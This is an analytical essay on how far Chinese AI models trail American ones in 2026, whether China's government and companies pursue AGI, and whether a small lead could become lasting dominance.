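| Difficulty of the benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in percentage points | Weaker model's shortfall, relative to the stronger |
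|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (easy) | 99.55% | 99.83% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 150 (moderate) | 80.2% | 91.7% | 11.5 | 12.5% |
| 170 (very hard) | 6.9% | 16.8% | 9.9 | 59% |

The models are the same in every row, so a developer or newspaper could truthfully report that China is 0.3 percent behind or 59 percent behind.

Real tests show the same pattern. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model correctly answered 98.6 percent of one set of school competition mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview answered 99.5 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

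Stanford's figure is also hard to interpret because its AI Index has compared the two countries by their models' ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. At a rating of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so voters prefer the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. Voters also tend to ask questions that both models can handle, so the difficult tasks on which frontier models differ most have little influence on the ratings.

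Percentage gaps are still useful for tracking one measure over time. If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same method throughout, the drop from 10–15 percent to 6 percent is good evidence that Chinese models were catching up. Converting the gap into months would require knowing how quickly American scores were rising on the same tests.

### Estimates of seven and eight months

Estimates based on a broad set of tests agree fairly well for most of the period since 2023. Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day, worked out when American models had reached that level, and found an average lag of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier during those years was American. The calculation ends in December 2025, so it includes neither Kimi K3 nor the American releases of 2026.

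CAISI's estimate of about eight months comes from its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, after checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than V4 on CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

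DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and two of them were tests that developers could not have trained on. V4 scored far below GPT-5.5 on both: 44 percent to 78 on PortBench, and 46 percent to 79 on a set of abstract visual puzzles. On public mathematics tests, the two models were within three points of each other.

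One explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. American developers have the same incentive, but these results suggest that they rely on such tuning less. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but other estimates also show a lag. Epoch AI's scores also put V4 at least eight months behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself conceded in its technical paper that the model was roughly three to six months behind.

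By July CAISI had found a smaller gap. It judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes the four-month figure from a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Epoch AI likewise found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This doesn't directly compare Chinese and American models, though most of the leading open models are Chinese. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because American scores rose unevenly, so the estimated lag depends on the method even with the same index.

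### Compute and money

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, one of China's best models of 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. It estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as many. Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative because the companies do not publish them, but a modest error could not account for gaps this large.

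The difference in results was far smaller. K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, came within about a point of it on the ECI. It also scored 20 points above the original GPT-4, which used five times as much compute. Better methods explain this, and they spread quickly. A laboratory that follows another can skip the failed experiments that led to a working approach.

Chinese developers have also been good at cutting costs. They favour mixture-of-experts models, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) puts its price per word of output at half that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But Chinese models are not always cheaper to use. CAISI compared DeepSeek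 V4 with an American model of similar ability and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

A shortage of chips still puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, however efficient they are, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same techniques to larger computers. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a company can run after training, which scaling01 argues would matter greatly in an all-out contest. A country that could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model would have an advantage that the lag on benchmarks doesn't reflect.

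Chinese chips have begun to fill part of the gap. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any hardware from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. By the end of June, LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a popular model can be trained on Chinese chips, but not that China can make enough of those chips to train the largest models.

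American AI also attracts far more private investment, with $109 billion in 2024 against $9 billion in China, according to Stanford's AI Index. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out state funds and what companies like Alibaba spend from their own profits, but they show how much more easily an American start-up can raise money. Investors have since become more interested in Chinese AI companies. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, as CAISI reports, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

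### How much distillation explains

American companies often attribute Chinese progress to distillation. Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders can't usually see those probabilities in a closed model, so they train their own model on its answers instead. They can also have the stronger model grade several answers their own model gives to a question, then train their model to favour the answers with high grades.

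OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is good evidence of large-scale distillation, even though it comes from a competitor, but much weaker evidence of how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

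Anthropic's own breakdown gives a reason to doubt that copying has a large effect on model quality. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax's M3, from June 2026, scored 147.8 on the ECI, almost ten points below Moonshot's Kimi K3. The comparison does not rule out a large effect, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and a few well-chosen examples can improve a model more than many careless ones.

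scaling01 looked for traces of distillation in the timing of Chinese progress. From about the autumn of 2025, Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index rose faster than American ones, despite the American advantages in compute and data. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would the general ease of following, or a decision to train for the public tasks in that index. scaling01 concludes only that distillation accounts for some part of the gain.

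K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* similarly suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible because American companies restrict what their public models will do in that field, which leaves less to copy. But K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had simply concentrated on ordinary programming.

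Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it can help Chinese labs narrow the gap but is unlikely to put them ahead. They also can't distill models that American companies keep for internal use.

### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates count from the day a company makes a model available, and American companies sometimes wait before releasing one. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations received the model in April, and the public got Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, in June. For three and a half months, a comparison of public models could have understated how capable Anthropic's best model was. Chinese companies must have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing, which would make their delays shorter.

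In July scaling01 predicted that talk of China catching up would end once Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The prediction failed on one index, from Artificial Analysis, which gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points when it was introduced on 23 October, compared with 53 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison calls this the first time an open-weight model has scored so highly against the frontier. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as K3 with further training, so Moonshot made the gain in three months without building a larger model.

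### The gap at the end of 2026

Moonshot was nearly level with the best American models for 17 days. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, ten points above Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place the following week. DeepSeek's latest release, V4.1 Flash, was already below K3.1 Pro in October.

The ECI also shows China behind, but by a wider gap. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, and later found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 matches the American frontier of February or March, so if K3 were still China's best model, the lag in early December would be nine to ten months. K3.1 Pro is better than K3, so that is an upper limit. For a lower limit, Le Fil IA put K3.1 Pro about one month behind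 at its release, on the index most favorable to Chinese models, and the six weeks since then bring that to about two and a half months. The lag at the end of 2026 is therefore probably between two and a half and nine months.

That range includes the most pessimistic recent forecast for China. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. The forecast is credible if the jump to Fable 5.2 marks a faster American pace. If Moonshot kept improving at its pace up to July, about 14 ECI points a year, it would match Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2027, nearly 11 months after that model's release. The gains in K3.1 Pro could bring that date forward.

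China's frontier language models are still weaker than America's, but how much weaker depends on the work. A company that wants a website or a routine program would lose little by choosing K3.1 Pro, and would save money. The American lead is clearest in advanced mathematics, cyberattacks and software tasks that no developer has seen before. Performance in these areas also better indicates which country is nearer to AGI, because AGI would have to cope with problems it was not trained on.

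## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but it has never publicly set a goal of reaching AGI first. The heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say openly that AGI is their goal. People who disagree about whether "China" is racing often have different Chinese actors in mind.

### National plans from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the country's best-known AI target in July 2017. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in DigiChina's translation, called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, its theories, technologies and applications would be world-leading, and China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage" and called AI a new focus of international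 competition.

That is the language of a government that wants to win, but its numerical targets were for industry size. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (roughly $1.4 trillion). The head of the state planning commission cited the 10-trillion figure again in March 2026, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing.

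General AI had only a small place in the 2017 plan. It comes up in the first of eight areas of basic research, in a phrase DigiChina translated as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Elsewhere the State Council asked for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but that passage is about people and machines working together.

China's leadership first addressed general AI as a distinct subject in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Politburo, made up of 24 of the Communist Party's most senior officials, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. ChinaTalk, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, thought this was the first use of the term in a statement attributed to President Xi Jinping. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*,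 saw the Politburo's statement and the city of Beijing's new subsidies for large models as a clear shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind.

The national leadership did not follow this up with an AGI programme. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi chaired a Politburo session on AI. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), told officials in its headline to be "strongly oriented toward applications". DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* points out that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even language models. Zheng Nanning, the expert who addressed the session, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition.

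The AI Plus initiative followed in August 2025. The main targets in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) concern adoption. New smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) should reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the initiative never mentions AGI. But this is weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI, because a policy for spreading AI through the economy would naturally focus on adoption. The State Council also backed "multi-path technology exploration" and faster work on very large computing clusters, which a government interested in AGI would want too.

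The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, is better evidence because it sets priorities for the whole government until 2030. In a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, the government promises to encourage innovation in agents, robotics and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the phrase is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document but still presents it as concerning.

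The government attached no date or budget to the phrase. In the next sentence, it named "high-value application scenarios" as a key driver of model development. It committed only to feasibility studies for the enormous computing clusters that American companies consider essential to AGI.

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads the plan's word "exploring" as a hedge by officials who are not convinced that making today's models bigger is the only way to more general AI. Concordia AI agrees that the wording implies neither a near-term deadline nor confidence in one method. The premier's annual work report, issued the same month, does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), concludes that Beijing thinks AGI belongs in a five-year plan but is not urgent enough for a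 one-year plan.

Beijing's caution about AGI does not extend to AI in general. Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the same DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in its predecessor. He also found language about winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", which he compares to that of the American AI Action Plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models, but MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers found it newly confident.

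Even half a sentence in a five-year plan can affect funding in China. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that provincial leaders' chances of promotion usually depend on the plan's priorities. Some of them may fund general AI simply because the plan now includes it.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "having many uses", so the term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A system that translates documents, writes software and reads X-rays might qualify as general-purpose without matching people at most cognitive tasks. Costigan argues that the Chinese word refers to the range of uses, while American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence.

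William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown's CSET, think people make too much of the difference between "AGI" and the Chinese term, which translates as "general artificial intelligence" (GAI). In an interview published as Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they credit the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel called AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

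This is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean by the term, but officials can use it differently. Heide reports that when the state-run Economic Daily explained the Politburo's 2023 statement, it defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That describes more than a versatile tool, but doesn't compare the system's ability with a human's. A company could claim to have met the definition well before it had AGI in the English sense.

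Local officials have used the term even more loosely. In late 2023 the province of Anhui co-hosted a national "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition", which attracted more than 300 teams, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Some winners could receive large subsidies if they set up their projects in the province. Because the contest was for applications, the term probably referred to general-purpose AI rather than to AGI, which nobody has built.

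How long China appears to have pursued AGI also depends on translation. Trivium China calls the 2026 plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but the same Chinese characters appear in the 2017 plan, where DigiChina translated them as "common AI". Translating the term as "AGI" every time makes it look as if China has pursued AGI continuously for nine years, but some researchers and executives plainly do mean AGI, so "general-purpose AI" isn't always right either.

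### The argument that China is running different races

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a superintelligence race mostly to American actors. He argues that China shows little sign of trying to reach superintelligence first. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he does call it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

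Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers regard current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. It is also unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI as Americans define it. They want to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and wider use of AI serves that aim without any breakthrough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

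The government's reaction to DeepSeek supports the view that China is not racing to reach AGI first. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was an obvious occasion to mobilise, but Beijing responded with AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI through the economy. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks the race to AGI will decide the fate of the free world, wrote in 2024 of what would follow "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for it, which implies he believed it had not yet done so.

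Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would need. The Five-Year Plan does provide for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. Training a frontier model usually requires many thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so idle machines in distant cities are a poor substitute for one large cluster.

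Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are running three other races: efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI with physical machines. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips and capital, to bet everything on scale. China has a strong industrial base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers, all of which help with both adoption and robotics. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the Five-Year Plan puts AI for robots in the same tier as quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

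These experts are not an independent sample of opinion, because Transformer's reporter chose whom to quote and has written a paper on the race narrative with Ó hÉigeartaigh. But people with other outlooks have reached similar conclusions. *China's AI Strategy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also describes China as racing to embed AI throughout its economy rather than to make AGI breakthroughs.

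The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues that Beijing pursues both AI adoption and AGI because each helps the other. Adoption brings in revenue and political support, while frontier research gives China models that no foreign government can cut off. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of separate races. Google sells AI while trying to build AGI, and a Chinese company that learns to train models more cheaply can spend the savings on training a stronger one.

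Jamestown's evidence that AGI has become central to state strategy is weaker. Jamestown cites an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 that discussed "general large models", but the ministry used "general" to distinguish these from models built for a single industry. Jamestown also treats the AI Plus targets for agents as a benchmark for "applied AGI", but the State Council did not use that term, and a government can promote AI assistants without pursuing AGI.

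### Company leaders who want AGI

The evidence from Chinese companies is much stronger. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that his company was putting research ahead of applications, which was almost the reverse of the government's emphasis. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, and the leaders of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, have also named AGI as a goal.

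Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has gone furthest in declaring AGI a goal. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, announced in February 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective. That September, he told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which he described as AI able to improve itself and surpass people.

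Executives have commercial reasons to talk this way. Ambitious goals attract researchers and investors, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such projects would use. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has commercial reasons too, and few people conclude that OpenAI has no interest in AGI. It would be inconsistent to believe American executives and dismiss Chinese ones who make almost identical statements.

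Funding is a partial check on their sincerity. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised from funding rounds and its stock market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Whatever Zhipu's leaders wanted, that gap made it hard for the company to reach AGI first by training the largest models.

But a company may want to build AGI even if it can't afford to, and some companies are now less short of money. In February 2025, Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu promised in September to spend more. Zhipu could also raise far more than before, because its value rose steeply after its listing. Moonshot's recent results make its founder's ambition more credible than it was when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote.

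Charles Sun, a Yale researcher in the DigiChina forum, suggests a commercial reason for companies to publish their models' weights even in a race. When compute is scarce, he argues, it can make business sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency. Publishing also helps a company that is behind win users and recruit talent. It is therefore weak evidence against an AGI goal, but if a company suddenly stopped publishing its best models, that would suggest its priorities had changed.

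### State-backed research into other routes

Many prominent Chinese scientists want to build general AI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city government and two national ministries helped establish it in 2020. Its researchers try to build agents with the basic mental abilities of a person, such as understanding a physical scene and working out what others intend. Zhu argues that true AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, the only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) working in China, holds the same view.

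Chinese official documents referred to several routes to general AI years before the 2026 Five-Year Plan. In May 2023 the Beijing city government promised to explore "new paths" to general AI, meaning embodied systems and systems modelled on the brain. The 2026 plan uses nearly the same Chinese phrase. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a general AI programme with five branches, including AI for science and AI that understands three-dimensional space. The national plan's wording probably reflects this tradition of supporting several research fields at once more than a decision to compete with OpenAI by following the same route.

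This research complicates the claim that China is running different races. Chan treats physical integration as an alternative to pursuing AGI, but Zhu and Yao think AGI requires a machine that learns by acting in the world. A ministry could see a humanoid robot as a factory tool while the scientist who designed it sees it as an AGI experiment. If Zhu and Yao are right, China could be making progress towards AGI in places where American analysts aren't looking for it. If progress continues to come mainly from language models and compute, these institutes will matter less than DeepSeek and Moonshot.

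State support for such work is some evidence of a race, but not strong evidence. Governments fund speculative research for many reasons, including prestige and training scientists. An institute that doubts the leading American method is also unlikely to organise its work around beating American companies to the next model. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by Transformer, says the American story that one laboratory will reach AGI and open a new era for humanity is largely missing from most Chinese discussion.

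### Who "China" is

These groups control different resources, and no single one of them speaks for all the others.

| Group | What it controls | Position on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | National priorities and senior appointments | Wants to lead in AI, has called for attention to general AI, has set no AGI deadline |
| Central ministries | Industrial policy, regulation and research grants | Emphasise industrial growth and human control |
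| Local governments | Subsidies, computing centres and institutes | Several fund "general AI", from basic research to application contests |
| Companies | What to train and whether to publish it | Leaders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba name AGI as a goal |
| Scientists | Research directions and some advice to officials | Many want general AI but disagree about how to build it |

People who believe in the race often attribute a company's ambition to the state. Jamestown cites Wu's speech on superintelligence as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu runs a private company, and his view does not appear in that year's official documents. The planning commission, according to Transformer, has compared AI in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies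 but which no country kept to itself.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they assume the whole country shares the government's restraint. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". That fairly described who was ahead in 2025, but it left out Chinese founders who were trying to catch up and had said that AGI was their goal.

China and the United States should also be judged by the same standard. The US government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Neither country clearly counts as racing if that requires a government AGI programme, but both do if ambitious companies are enough. The American companies started earlier and have far more compute.

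The Chinese government and AI companies can still influence each other's goals. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises leading companies a larger part in national research decisions and more freedom to choose their technical methods. A founder who wants AGI could therefore pursue it with public support even if Xi never adopts the goal. The government can also influence what companies build. Sun describes a proposed 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, along with cheaper electricity for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Companies that want those benefits have a reason to build what ministries and factories will buy. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finalised the plan.

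### What public documents can reveal

A government that wanted to reach AGI first might not announce it. China secretly developed the atomic bomb it tested in 1964, and a public AGI target today could bring tighter American export controls. Published plans also reveal little about military research. But they can overstate the government's ambitions too, because officials like to include fashionable technologies. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for MERICS, a German research institute on China, Arcesati finds "a lot of hype" in Beijing's embrace of AI.

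The government's spending and use of compute are harder to disguise. An AGI project on the American model would need huge numbers of advanced chips in a few places, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. Outsiders would probably notice some of this through satellite images, chip purchases or the disappearance of well-known scientists from public work. The lack of such signs is better evidence against a large secret project than any official wording, but it is much weaker evidence against a small laboratory following one of the other routes to AGI.

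Beijing's position in the second half of 2026 fits the same pattern. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September to discuss AI security. The day before, Rapley (2026) wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that the Chinese authorities were happy for America to slow down if it feared losing control of its systems, but did not intend to slow their own progress. He compares the American approach to a series of sprints and the Chinese approach to a marathon.

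China could refuse to slow AI development without racing to AGI. A government that mainly wants economic growth would refuse any general limit on AI, and one that is behind would dislike a pause that preserved its rival's lead. China's response to a limit on only the most powerful future systems would be better evidence, because such a limit would barely hinder a strategy focused on adopting AI across the economy. If Beijing rejected that limit even when it also applied to American companies and inspectors could verify compliance, the case that China wanted AGI for itself would be stronger.

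The leadership could also change its mind quickly. Trivium China points out that officials included AI agents in the Five-Year Plan even though agents had become popular only a few months before it appeared. If Xi concludes from a future model that AGI is near and would decide the balance of power, he could act before the next plan in 2031.

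## Would the first country to build AGI gain lasting dominance?

Being first to build AGI would matter most if the winner could stop everyone else from ever catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a lead in technology and other areas sufficient for "complete world domination". That is a high bar, since the United States has had the world's strongest military for decades without coming close to it.

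### How a few months could become decades

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for such an advantage in Situational Awareness. It has four steps.

1. AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, and a company can run as many of them as its chips allow.
2. Research speeds up. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could fit ten years of progress in algorithms into less than one. The gain would be like having at least 100,000 times as much compute.
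3. The leader enters this period first, so a head start of a few months could separate AI that roughly matches people from AI that far exceeds them.
4. The leader sets these systems to work on weapons and factories, and gets through a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model for what a lead in superintelligence could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights for tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

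He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He considers several possible obstacles to the second step, including a shortage of compute for experiments, but doubts that any would do more than slow it.

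Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "runaway advantage" for whoever first has AI that can build better AI. He wants democracies to get there first. They would sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and would use AI to strengthen their own armed forces. In his view, a coalition that achieved predominance in AI could then defend itself and limit what autocracies did with the technology. According to *The AGI entente delusion*, by the MIT physicist Tegmark, Amodei has called this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China". Tegmark argues that it would damage American security.

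The entente is also meant to make AI safer. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want America to get ahead partly so that it can slow down. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were even, both would have a rational reason to keep pushing the technology forward. Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to allow, for example, a six-month delay for safety work during an intelligence explosion, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one.

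Amodei would want to keep powerful AI from autocracies even if no country could dominate the world. Several rival powers might balance one another while each used AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow. An American lead alone would do little to prevent that, because surveillance does not depend on frontier models.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader has a head start of L months, and its research then speeds up by a factor of s. If the follower goes through the same speed-up L months later, the leader's eventual advantage, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is

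advantage = L × s.

During a fourfold speed-up, a six-month lead grows to 24 months of progress. The gap is six months when the leader's speed-up begins. Each month after that, the leader makes four months of progress and the follower makes one, so the gap grows by three. After half a year the gap reaches 24 months, and it stops growing because the follower's own speed-up begins.

Two years is far less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Turning a six-month lead into a 20-year one would take a fortyfold speed-up. The present gap between American and Chinese models is probably between two and a half and nine months, so turning it into 20 years would take a speed-up of between 27 and 96 times. Aschenbrenner's own figures fit the formula, but they use a much longer lead than America has. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which would make a lead of two to three years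 worth 20 to 30 years.

The result changes if the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose research runs at four times the old pace for the first half-year, eight times for the second, and continues to double every six months. The same six-month head start then equals two years of research at the old pace by the end of the first half-year, four by the end of the second and 32 by the end of the fifth. The size of the lead therefore depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is unsettled, because AI might keep finding more efficient algorithms even if extra data and compute brought shrinking gains.

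The formula also assumes that the follower gets no help and that the leader can use every discovery immediately. The table shows what happens without those assumptions, if research still speeds up fourfold.

| What happens | Head start in months | Speed-up | Advantage in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, immediate use | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| The follower copies the leader's methods within four months | 4 | 4 | 16 |
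| The follower steals the model and needs a month to get it running | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Half the work of putting new weapons into service cannot go faster | 6 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Copying within four months and slow deployment | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Even a perfect automated scientist would give a country only a modest military lead if factories, testing and training stayed slow. If half the work took a quarter of the time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.6 times as fast.

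### Whether a leader could keep its secrets

Arbel and Tokson think copying would erase most leads, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Keeping methods secret protects a lead only partly. The release of OpenAI's first reasoning model was enough to show competitors that the approach worked and was worth funding. An American company that moves faster may therefore speed up its Chinese competitors too.

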